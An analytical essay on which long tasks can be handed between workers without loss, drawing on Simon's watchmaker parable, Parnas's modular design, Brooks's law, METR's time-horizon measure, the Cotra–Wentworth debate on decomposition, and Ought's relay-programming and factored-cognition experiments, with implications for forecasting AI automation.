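# Which long tasks can be handed between workers without loss, and what this means for automation

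## What it means to hand over a long task

A long-horizon task, such as auditing a bank or writing a large computer program, takes one skilled person days, weeks or longer, and its later steps depend on the earlier ones. People often leave such tasks half done because they resign, fall ill or move to something more urgent, and somebody else has to take over. A handover is the point at which one worker stops and another continues from the notes, products and explanations left behind. Some long tasks are almost unaffected by a handover, while others are delayed by weeks or never recover. This difference has begun to matter for forecasts about automation. An AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps) often begins a session much as a newcomer begins a job, with notes but no memory of the earlier work.

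A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast of AI progress that Thane Ruthenis posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, proposed a simple test for telling such tasks apart. In this thought experiment, an employer fires Alice partway through a long task and replaces her with Bob, a clever generalist who has never seen the project. Bob gets a very short time to talk to Alice or look through her notes and work products. If he can then continue smoothly, the task is transferable, or "tag-team-able" in the commenter's word. If he flounders until he has spent weeks on the project, the task is familiarity-dependent.

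Bob must be able to take over from Alice at any moment. Many projects have one or two points where a new team can easily step in, such as between designing a bridge and building it, but a task does not pass if there are long stretches when nobody could replace Alice. Bob also may not start again from scratch, because that is always possible and amounts to doing the task twice. Most real work falls somewhere between a clean pass and a clean failure, so it makes more sense to ask how transferable a task is than whether it is transferable.

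### What Bob brings and what he lacks

The test works only if Bob is good enough for the job. If he cannot read a balance sheet, he will fail at Alice's audit because he was a bad hire, not because of the handover. So Bob must have general skill, meaning what a competent person in the trade knows before starting any particular project. He lacks context, which is everything about this particular task that a worker must know to take the next step well. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR's page of AI measurements, lists previous conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing codebase as examples of what most real-world work draws on.

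The commenter's example was someone building a new company or software system, who accumulates many ideas about who does what, which constraints are real and which parts of the software depend on which others. None of these ideas are on the internet, and they depend on one another. This interdependence causes most of the difficulty in a handover. Bob can look up five hundred separate facts as he needs them, but if each fact changes what the others mean, he has to keep many of them in mind before any one is useful.

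Alice has a familiarity with the task that Bob lacks. By spending time on it, she has absorbed the context so thoroughly that she uses it without looking it up. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which she has not written down and perhaps could not. She may know that the client's "urgent" means Thursday, or that a certain test fails every few weeks for no reason worth investigating.

Bob can therefore run into trouble in two ways. The notes may lack information he needs, which Alice could sometimes have prevented by being more careful. Or the notes may be complete, but Bob cannot use them because he has not yet learned the concepts behind them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the second problem in the comments under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a woman who knows no linear algebra and makes progress over weeks or months with textbooks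 and a scratchpad. Her notes make sense to her because she has been learning all along. If she could send the scratchpad back in time to herself on the first day, Byrnes argues, it would not help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the concepts used in the notes.

Byrnes tells the story to make a point about language models, but it applies to people regardless. It needs one correction, because notes can let a second worker catch up much faster than the first worker made the discoveries, even if catching up still takes a long time. With a good textbook, a student can learn in one term ideas that mathematicians needed decades to find. Catch-up time, the time a new worker needs before he or she can do useful work on the task, is usually a fraction of the time the first worker spent, but the size of that fraction still has to be determined.

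Linear algebra is now a general skill that can be learned from books in any library, but it was once context. When Arthur Cayley was working out the theory of matrices in the nineteenth century, only the people working on it knew it. Publication and teaching turned it into something that a Bob can bring to a task. The line between skill and context therefore moves, and it moves faster in trades that write things down.

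Long tasks often demand a lot of both know-how and context, so it is easy to blame one for difficulties caused by the other. The LessWrong post *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* observes that many of the longer tasks in METR's tests are cryptography or machine learning challenges, which require practical know-how that is hard to pick up from a web search. (The post expresses doubt that this explains why AI models fail at them.) A trained cryptographer could start one of these long, hard challenges with only the instructions, because it requires almost no context at the outset, though it may require more after the first day's false starts.

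### Three ways of sharing work

Several people can complete a long task in different ways. They can work one after another, as when Bob replaces Alice in the test. They can work side by side on unrelated pieces. Or a manager can oversee the whole task, delegate parts of it, and combine the results as they come in. A task that can be done in one of these ways may well be unsuited to another.

Driving a lorry from Lisbon to Warsaw is easy to hand over partway. The relief driver needs the address, the papers and a brief note on the brakes. But two drivers cannot drive the two halves of the route at the same time, and a manager would have little to delegate.

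In a clinic with fifty patients in long courses of psychotherapy, fifty therapists can work side by side without speaking to one another. But if one patient changes therapist in the fourth month, much of what the patient and first therapist had built up is lost. METR would not count the clinic's caseload as one long task. On its definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching ten million words for a few hidden items is not a long task either. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. The definition guards against the common practice of overstating a task's length by adding up short jobs.

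The director of a feature film delegates the costumes, sound and sets to specialists and judges their work against an idea of the whole film. If the producers replace the director halfway through the shoot, the costumes still fit, but the idea that connected them to everything else is lost. If two directors each shot half the script at the same time, the halves would probably not work as a single film.

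Delegation also depends on decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that people can do with little knowledge of the other parts. LessWrong commenters disagree about how hard it is to find the right places to split. One says that doing it well is difficult work that can't be left as an afterthought. Another replies that bureaucracies, for all their flaws, keep much of modern civilisation running, and that their successes go unnoticed because nothing newsworthy happens. A third suggests that real organisations get by because people inside them ignore a bad division of labour when it gets in the way of something useful. If that is right, delegation in practice relies on workers who know more about the whole task than their own part requires, and a scheme that kept each worker ignorant of the rest would do worse than one would expect from the organisation chart.

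### What "without loss" can mean

Suppose a task would take Alice a hundred working days, and she leaves after fifty. Bob needs ten days to catch up and then works at her speed. The job takes 110 days of labour and finishes ten days late.

If the employer cares about the date, Bob can start on day 40 and read about the work while Alice is still doing it. The product is then finished on day 100 as planned, but the employer still pays for 110 days of work, and Alice loses some hours to Bob's questions. Alternatively, Bob can skip the reading. The product is then finished on time with no extra labour, but it is worse, perhaps because one contract clause contradicts another or because Bob reintroduces a bug that Alice had fixed.

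"Without loss" may mean the same quality, the same total labour or the same finishing date, and an employer can often preserve two of these by accepting a loss in the third. Anyone claiming that a task is transferable therefore needs to specify which of them must hold. That depends on the employer, since a hospital cannot accept lower quality and a newspaper cannot miss its publication date. Where labour is very cheap, as it may be with many copies of one AI system, a large amount of extra labour might be tolerable. Quality is the hardest of the three to monitor. Extra days appear on the payroll at once, but a drop in quality can stay hidden for months, so a manager who checks only the schedule and the budget will judge a bad handover a success.

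### Four tasks on the scale

Four ordinary kinds of work illustrate the range from work that is transferable to work that depends on familiarity, although their exact positions in that range are judged rather than measured.

Routine support tickets are among the easier tasks to hand over. A ticket opens and closes within hours, the customer's history is on the screen, and Bob can take the next one in the queue once he knows the product. By METR's standard, such a ticket is hardly a long task. The exception is a ticket that has been open for three weeks, with five failed fixes and a customer who has already explained the problem to four people, because it has accumulated its own context.

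Translating a technical manual is slightly harder to hand over. It may take months, but if Bob takes over from Alice, he can read the source text and her finished chapters. He also needs a record of her decisions, such as which of two near-synonyms she chose for "valve" and whether she calls the reader "you" or "the operator". A term list holds most of these, so he might lose only a day. A novel would be harder because the decisions concern voice, which a translator cannot record in a list.

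Maintaining an old codebase is well towards the other end. Bob can read every line of the code, but he can't learn from it why an odd line exists or what broke the last time somebody removed it. He can probably make small repairs in his first week, but he may be slow for months at changes that touch many parts at once. The commenter who proposed the test remarked that a self-contained problem limits how much idiosyncratic detail a worker has to take in. For an old codebase that limit is very high, if there is one at all.

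Pursuing a research hunch depends on familiarity about as much as any work does. After eight months of odd readings, Alice suspects that an effect is real, but she cannot fully explain why. Her notebook records the failed experiments, but perhaps not her sense of which failures were informative. If Bob took over, he could run the next experiment on her list, but for some time he would be guessing which one to run after that, and he might reasonably drop the idea. If he did, nobody would learn what was lost, because nobody knows what Alice would have found.

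A reply in the *Bear Case* discussion raised a difficulty that applies all along this scale. A task may look transferable once it is finished and everybody can see which facts mattered, yet not be transferable partway through. At each step the worker has to decide what to keep, and deciding well may require the familiarity that a transferable task was supposed not to need. When Alice writes her notes, she has to guess what Bob will want to know before either of them has seen the rest of the task.

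### Length, and the two questions it leaves open

How easily a task can be handed over does not depend much on its length. Translating a five-thousand-page manual could take a translator two years and still be easy to hand over, while a delicate negotiation might be impossible to hand over without loss by its third day. However, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks is based on task length.

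A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to complete most of them while being timed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third,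 and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The people it timed also had little or no context for the tasks, so a horizon of 16 hours is closer to two days of a new contractor's work than to two days of Alice's.

Forecasters watch the time horizon to estimate when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If all long tasks were alike, a horizon that kept growing from hours to weeks to months would lead there more or less directly. If they differ as the test suggests, an AI system might handle transferable tasks of any length and still be a poor substitute for someone who has spent a year on a project. The implications for automation then depend on how much paid work is transferable and whether AI that could do only that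 work would be transformative. The commenter who proposed the test thought it would not be, while someone who replied guessed, without much confidence, that such AI would already be enough to speed up AI research significantly.

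## How the structure of a task sets the cost of a handover

Whether a long task can change hands without loss depends largely on how its parts fit together. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a call undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

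### The watchmakers' arithmetic

Simon supposed a 1% chance that the phone will ring each time a watchmaker adds a part. To finish a watch, Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and his chance of doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but his chance of finishing each one without a call is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

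From these numbers, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly, and he loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts on average, against 5), but Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies. Multiplying 20,000 by 20 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

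The true figure is about half as large. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and gives a corrected calculation. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average. Before each try, the watchmaker must have assembled all the earlier parts, so the expected number of steps for k parts is S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1). This works out as:

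S(k) = T × (Tᵏ − 1) / (T − 1)

With p at 1%, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast. Simon's estimate was too high because it in effect counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. That is about right for attempts cut short by a call, but nine in ten succeed, and those take all ten steps.

The corrected formula also shows how much the result depends on how often the phone rings. If it rang a tenth as often, Tempus would need about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, and Tempus might have kept his shop. An employer whose staff rarely leave can run a badly structured project for years, and may discover the problem only when several people resign at once. Tempus also didn't need all of Hora's subassemblies. At the original 1% rate, building ten blocks of a hundred parts and then joining them takes about 1,740 steps, so these few stopping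 points would have saved him nearly all the wasted work.

A stopping point is much more useful if the next worker can tell that the work up to there is sound. Simon gives the example of a lock with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Trying combinations blindly takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The clicks would also make the job easy to hand over. Alice could leave after four dials, and Bob would need to know only which four she had finished. Without the clicks, she could leave him only a list of failed combinations.

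### What a newcomer has to know

When Alice leaves a project, her understanding of it is lost, though the half-finished product stays intact, unlike Tempus's watch. Bob has to rebuild as much of that understanding as he needs for the next step. He needs a lot if his part of the project depends heavily on all the other parts.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will take days to even out. One can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over a few hours. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average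 temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon makes a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles and groups the cubicles by room. The large numbers then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. Few conceivable systems have this property, and the smaller ε must be, the fewer qualify. Simon argues that such systems are nevertheless common in nature and in organisations, where most employees deal mainly with their own department.

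If a project has this structure, Bob can take over one "room" by learning what is in it and one fact about each of the others, such as a delivery date or a file format. But some parts of a project are closely linked to most of the others. Simon mentions that consumer spending has strong links to most industries in an economy. Large projects often have a part like this, such as a budget or a database that every team uses, and whoever takes it over has to learn a little about every part of the project.

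Workers can also choose where to divide a task. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treats it as a large project with several teams.

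One way to divide the program is to follow the flowchart, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so the teams have to design the tables together before any of them can get far. The other way is to build each module around one design decision that the programmers of other modules do not need to know about. For example, only the storage module depends on how the program stores its lines. The other modules call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word in line five. Parnas named this approach information hiding.

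Parnas noted that if the programmers decided to stop keeping every line in memory, or to pack the characters differently, they would have to alter every module in the flowchart version but only the storage module in the other. Someone who takes over printing in the flowchart version also has to learn something about reading, rotating and sorting, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought that people could understand the flowchart version only as a whole, but he called this his subjective judgement and did not time anyone learning either version.

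The two versions could turn into the same running program. Bob's job can therefore be easier or harder depending on how Alice divided the work, even when the product is identical. A customer who tests only the finished program cannot tell whether another supplier could take it over. Good divisions may also have a drawback, since Parnas warned that the information-hiding version would run less efficiently unless programmers had special tools to assemble it.

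### A simple cost model

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how catch-up time adds up over a long project, though real projects will be messier.

Suppose a task would take W hours for one person who never left. Instead, a series of people work on it, each for a shift of s hours. Each of them spends c hours catching up at the start and w hours writing notes at the end, which leaves s − c − w hours for progress. The task then takes W/(s − c − w) shifts, and the total labour is:

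W × s / (s − c − w)

This slightly overstates the time lost to handovers, because the first worker has nothing to catch up on and the last has nobody to write for. If c + w is as long as the shift, nothing gets done, no matter how many people the employer hires. The results below are for a 400-hour task, with four hours of catching up and two of writing up per shift.

| Length of shift | Hours of progress per shift | Number of shifts | Total labour |
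|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1 | 400 | 2,800 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 | 200 | 1,600 hours |
| 16 hours | 10 | 40 | 640 hours |
| 40 hours | 34 | about 12 | about 471 hours |
| 160 hours | 154 | about 3 | about 416 hours |

Going from month-long shifts to week-long ones costs very little here, whereas going from two-day shifts to one-day shifts more than doubles the bill. An employer who is willing to pay for 800 hours, twice what Alice alone would need, can use shifts as short as 12 hours. (Forecasters call the shortest shift that fits within such a cap the decomposed time horizon.)

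Better notes can reduce the total labour even if they take longer to write. If Alice spends four hours on her notes instead of two, and this cuts Bob's catch-up time from four hours to one, the task takes about 1,070 hours of labour in eight-hour shifts instead of 1,600. But a worker who expects to stay has little reason to spend the extra time, because somebody else gets the benefit.

So far, the model has used the same catch-up time for every worker, but later workers often need longer because there is more to learn as the project grows. Suppose that catch-up time starts at four hours and rises by 0.1 hours for every hour of progress already made. With 40-hour shifts, the first ten workers together make about 221 hours of progress, and the next ten add only 77. Progress stalls as it approaches 340 hours, because a newcomer would then need the whole shift to catch up (38 hours) and write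 notes (two hours). The 400-hour task is therefore never finished.

In this example, workers would eventually finish the task if each shift were longer than 46 hours. But in the model, familiarity-dependence makes the minimum shift grow with the length of the task. If the task took 4,000 hours instead of 400, each worker would have to stay for more than 406 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work.

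Alternatively, Alice can divide the 400-hour task into four modules of 100 hours each. If newcomers have to catch up only on the module they join, 40-hour shifts no longer stall, and the four modules together take about 570 hours of labour. The task would still get done even if Alice needed another 100 hours to plan the division and the modules needed some further work to fit together. Adding more modules of the same size would not require longer shifts. Whether short shifts can complete a long project therefore depends largely on whether catch-up time grows with the whole project or only with the part at hand.

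### Errors that pile up

The model also assumes that only time is lost at a handover. If each handover instead preserved 98% of what matters, about 78% would be left after 12 handovers and about 2% after 200. Short shifts increase both the time spent catching up and the number of times something can get lost.

That calculation is too pessimistic if workers can recover what their predecessors forgot to mention. If each worker rediscovers a tenth of whatever is missing at the time, the share that survives settles at about 85%, however many handovers there are. Recovery is easiest when mistakes produce visible failures. A programmer who breaks a feature may find out within minutes because an automatic test fails, much as the click in Simon's lock confirms a correct setting. But if the programmer deletes an odd-looking line that is needed only once a year, for the annual accounts, the mistake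 may go unnoticed until after they have left the company.

Some knowledge, such as which designs Alice rejected, leaves no trace that a newcomer could use to recover it. Bob may try one of those designs again and lose a week or, worse, build it successfully and discover the drawback only after delivery. The 98% figure counts everything that matters equally, so it doesn't distinguish losing a convenient shortcut from losing the reason a bridge has an extra support.

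### When people work side by side

A task takes a long time when workers do it one after another, even if each handover goes well. An employer in a hurry will want several people to work on the parts at once, which replaces some of the handovers with conversations.

Frederick Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, explained why adding people to a project often disappoints. Twice as many people can reap a field of wheat in half the time, because they hardly need to talk. In software, each new person has to learn the technology, the aims and the plan, and adding more people doesn't shorten anyone's training. If everyone also has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep in touch, so two people form one pair but four form six. Brooks summarized this in what is now known as Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to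 a late software project makes it later."

Brooks's main example is a project that should take three people four months. After two months, they have completed only the first month's work, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people make progress during that month, so five people then have one month left to do seven person-months of work. Brooks concluded that the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined.

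Training alone does not produce that result. Five people could do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have finished after five. The team would have to lose about three more person-months for the newcomers to bring no benefit. Brooks attributed the remaining loss to extra testing and to dividing three people's work among five, which wastes some of what they had already done, but he did not quantify either. So in his own example, the law depends on how much extra work it takes to redivide the job partway through. If the original plan had already contained five separate parts, the manager might have been right to hire.

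The formula for pairs describes the worst case, in which everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. Fifty people then form 1,225 pairs. If they work in ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 145 pairs. A project whose parts are well separated can therefore employ many more people, provided the team leaders can convey what matters in the time they have.

The economist Phil Trammell, in an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that an assembly line could not improve arbitrarily fast however many engineers its owner hired to work on it. He blamed the slow communication between human brains, which makes it hard to divide a big project among people who only faintly understand their part in it. He added that AI might relax this limit if a single larger system could replace several separate minds, because the work would not have to be divided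 so finely.

### Does longer work divide more easily?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer, though the difficulty of dividing work might suggest the opposite. She made this argument in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026.

Cotra's shortest example is a bug that takes an hour to fix. Nobody would assign one person to read the error message and another to change the line of code, because each action depends on everything that came before it. A simple browser game, which takes about eight hours, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting one another. Whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the graphics work, so one person building the whole game is probably fastest. When a project takes a month, different people can work on pieces such as the checkout and the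 inventory panel, and a written design helps even someone working alone. Projects that take several person-years nearly always have milestones and a team. Cotra suspects that most software projects of this size are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

She allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. She also doubts that workers could do without understanding the whole project, because teams benefit from knowing things that their task lists leave out. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might take two months. Still, she expects this way of working to succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

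A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take, rather than how long one person would. For the tasks in METR's collection, which run from one second to perhaps 20 hours, the two times have been about the same. If longer tasks are easier to divide, a team would finish them sooner than one person would, and a project that would take one person a year might be only as difficult as a task of a few weeks. Time horizons based on one person's working time would then rise faster than before.

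Cotra's description of how people organise their work seems right for ordinary software. But it mostly concerns work done in parallel, and whoever builds the checkout may still be hard to replace halfway through. Dividing the work well does limit how much the replacement has to learn, which in the cost model determines whether the task gets finished or stalls.

There is also a selection effect, because nobody can do thirty person-years of work alone in a reasonable time. Large projects that resist division tend to fail or never start, so the finished ones are mostly those that somebody managed to divide. Simon made a similar argument about nature, that hierarchies were common because they were the complex forms that had had time to evolve. Saltzer points out that this is different from advising people to start a complex system by making it hierarchical. Likewise, Cotra's examples show that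 finished long projects are usually divisible, but they are much weaker evidence about long projects that nobody has yet attempted.

### Who finds the division?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who has worked at several start-ups, thinks finding where to divide a problem is the hard part. In his view, clean boundaries between parts of a problem are scarce, and people are bad at finding new ones. Anyone who could find them reliably would make a great deal of money. Choosing whom to trust with each part is also difficult, because a manager who knows little about a subject can't easily tell an expert from a convincing impostor. Even when a manager explains the whole problem without dividing it, staff often misunderstand its purpose and solve the wrong problem.

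An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that in his own work, ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the software, and nobody will think of that without knowing about both. He was sure that the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

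Wentworth was arguing against proposals to have an AI system answer difficult questions by delegating pieces of them to copies of itself, which then delegate smaller pieces to more copies. Such a scheme needs nearly every piece to divide well, since one that does not can ruin the answer. Employers do not need this, because they can give the divisible parts of a project to newcomers and leave the rest to someone who has been there for years. Wentworth also accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. Neither he nor his critics offered much measurement apart from relay experiments in which people passed a problem on every few minutes, which is a severe test of any division.

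The program that Parnas divided would take one person only a fortnight, but it supports Wentworth. Small-scale experiments suggested that most programmers would choose something like the flowchart version, which was the worse division. Parnas also realized only in hindsight that he had made a mistake in his own division. He had specified the order in which the rotating module would supply the rotated lines, which other programmers did not need to know and which ruled out some good designs.

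However, a good division can be reused. Parnas reports that when he and his colleagues divided up a translator for a simple computer language, the same division worked for several quite different kinds of translator, and many routines needed only slight changes. This helps to reconcile Cotra with Wentworth. Thousands of programmers have built online shops, so programmers know that the checkout and the inventory can be separate, whereas Cotra's mathematician has no such precedent. How new a project is may therefore matter more than how long it is, and a long project of a familiar kind is much more likely to be easy to hand over than a short one of a new kind.

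In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis objects that a task may look easy to hand over only in hindsight. The same objection applies to dividing a task into parts. The ten dials of Simon's lock are independent whether or not they click, but without the clicks nobody can set them one at a time. Similarly, a research problem might have five separate parts that people can see only after someone has solved it.

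Both objections bear on Cotra's caveat about the six-month project. Somebody has to do the two months of planning, and must learn enough about the whole project to know where to divide it. If the boundaries are found to be wrong in the fourth month, somebody with the same breadth of knowledge has to move them. Easy handovers in the rest of the project would then depend on one job that is itself hard to hand over. An AI agent that could manage only 80-hour tasks could not do that job unless the job could also be divided.

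## Experiments in which people passed a task on every few minutes

A few researchers have studied how much people can get done when they hand work over far more often than any employer would require. The research organisation Ought did this to test the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can solve hard intellectual problems by splitting them into self-contained parts, each done by someone who never sees the whole. Ought's standard for "self-contained" was strict: someone doing one part of a physics problem should be able to do it without knowing that physics is involved. In an ordinary team, by contrast, an engineer who designs brakes knows that they are for a car.

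The hypothesis matters to the proposals Wentworth criticised, in which an AI system delegates pieces of a question to copies of itself. Developers can collect examples of ten minutes of human work far more easily than examples of ten years of it, so they might train a system to imitate ten minutes of careful human work and then combine many copies. This is only useful if workers who each spend ten minutes on a task can achieve a lot together, which people can test without any AI.

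### The relay game

In 2017, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed a game called relay programming. The first player gets a hard programming puzzle by email, works on it for ten minutes, then writes the email the second player will receive. New players continue in the same way until someone solves the puzzle. Shlegeris's example puzzle was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. He doubted he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75% confident he could solve it in five hours.

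He suggested that the first player might spend the ten minutes thinking of three approaches and listing jobs at the top of the email. The next three players would each investigate one approach and summarise how promising it looked, and the player after them would read the summaries and pursue the best. Other players might only shorten their predecessors' notes.

Shlegeris expected the slowdown to vary with the task. He guessed that building the visible part of a web application would take less than twice as long in ten-minute shifts, because the next step is usually obvious. But he thought it likely that no number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way without translation tools. Ten-second shifts seemed impossible to him, and two-week shifts much easier.

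Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, under Ben Goldhaber. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, with a shared document for notes and a code editor. A relay ended when somebody found the answer that the website accepted.

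The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, but they spent only about 48 hours in total, or about 70 minutes per puzzle. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen of the puzzles attracted no more than about five players. Many relays therefore stopped before a lone programmer would necessarily have finished. The organisers concluded that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

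In one relay, on a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and found the answer. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest relay went through 41 players over nearly seven hours of work and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code that nobody found. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand the program and also search it for errors. The website only checks final answers, so players could not use it to test partial work.

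One player later said that some puzzles came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. In the cost model's terms, catch-up time was as long as the shift, so adding players could not have helped. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a defined next step, such as writing a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The player also compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break, when poor notes mean working everything out again.

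Players developed some remedies themselves. They used brackets and strike-throughs to show their successors what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying the notes. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to play this way, because a good turn often meant making less progress on the puzzle and leaving the next player better placed. It also recommended writing tests for finished parts so that later players could trust them. A reader of the results suggested having one player in every few only organise the notes, which might have made some of the unsolved puzzles solvable. At least one group of players had written down a similar plan, but Ought stopped working on the relay without comparing play with and without these organising turns.

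### Hiding the whole problem

Relay players could see the entire puzzle if they had time to read it, so the game tested frequent handovers more than factored cognition. Ought's other program, Mosaic, came closer to testing factored cognition. A participant could break a question into subquestions, which other people answered without seeing the rest.

In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people used Mosaic, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have answered many or all of the questions with more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the problems harder than necessary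 by making people frantic, and became more interested in limiting how much text each person could read and write.

Ought (2020) used such a limit to test whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

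The judges did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones. However, this result came from using almost the lowest score that any judge gave each step, a rule Ought chose after seeing the data. When Ought instead used the 25th-percentile score for each step and required at least 50%, the method accepted half of the true claims, but about 40% of the claims it accepted were false, compared with about 50% if it had accepted claims at random.

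Ought also tried simpler arguments, in which quotations directly supported the main claim, and could not show that longer arguments worked better. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that dividing an argument further makes it easier to judge.

Nine false claims passed under the second scoring rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, but the hints were scattered through it, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. The method also rejected 12 true claims, half of them partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, it can take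 a whole paragraph to show that a reviewer likes a film.

### Programs built from five-minute jobs

Volunteers often spend days or weeks learning about an open-source project before they can contribute, and many give up. To make contributing easier, the software engineering researcher Thomas LaToza and his colleagues developed microtask programming, in which people write software through short jobs that each concern one function (a small, named piece of a program) or one test. A customer describes the main functions, and a system called CrowdCode generates and assigns the jobs. Workers can leave a function half finished, with plain-English notes on what remains, and the system gives it to someone else.

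*Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 12 people used CrowdCode to program the rules of draughts. A turn at writing a function took 5.4 minutes on average, and most other jobs took less than four. In 14.25 hours of combined work, the group wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests, but did not finish. One participant liked having to keep less of the program in mind, while others wanted to know more about the rest of it.

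Some mistakes spread because the system gave workers no way to correct them. If someone specified the wrong data type in a function's description, the people who wrote its tests had to use that type, even if they noticed the mistake. LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers must be able to correct anything other workers have produced.

In a later paper, also called *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues added a review of each contribution and ran two five-hour sessions in which people built part of a drawing program. Participants submitted their first job after 14 and a half minutes on average. Reviewers gave 78% of these first attempts three or fewer points out of five, so those attempts went to a second person to improve. The median time for every type of job was under five minutes, although people were much slower the first time they did a new type.

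Across both sessions, the participants completed 1,008 jobs but wrote only 490 lines of code and 2,920 lines of tests in 44 hours. LaToza and colleagues attributed the slow progress to overhead, since each worker had to understand a function before adding to it. Reviewing alone took 37% of the time. Neither group quite finished. The researchers had to change or add about 6% of one group's code and 37% of the other's to make it pass tests the researchers had written themselves.

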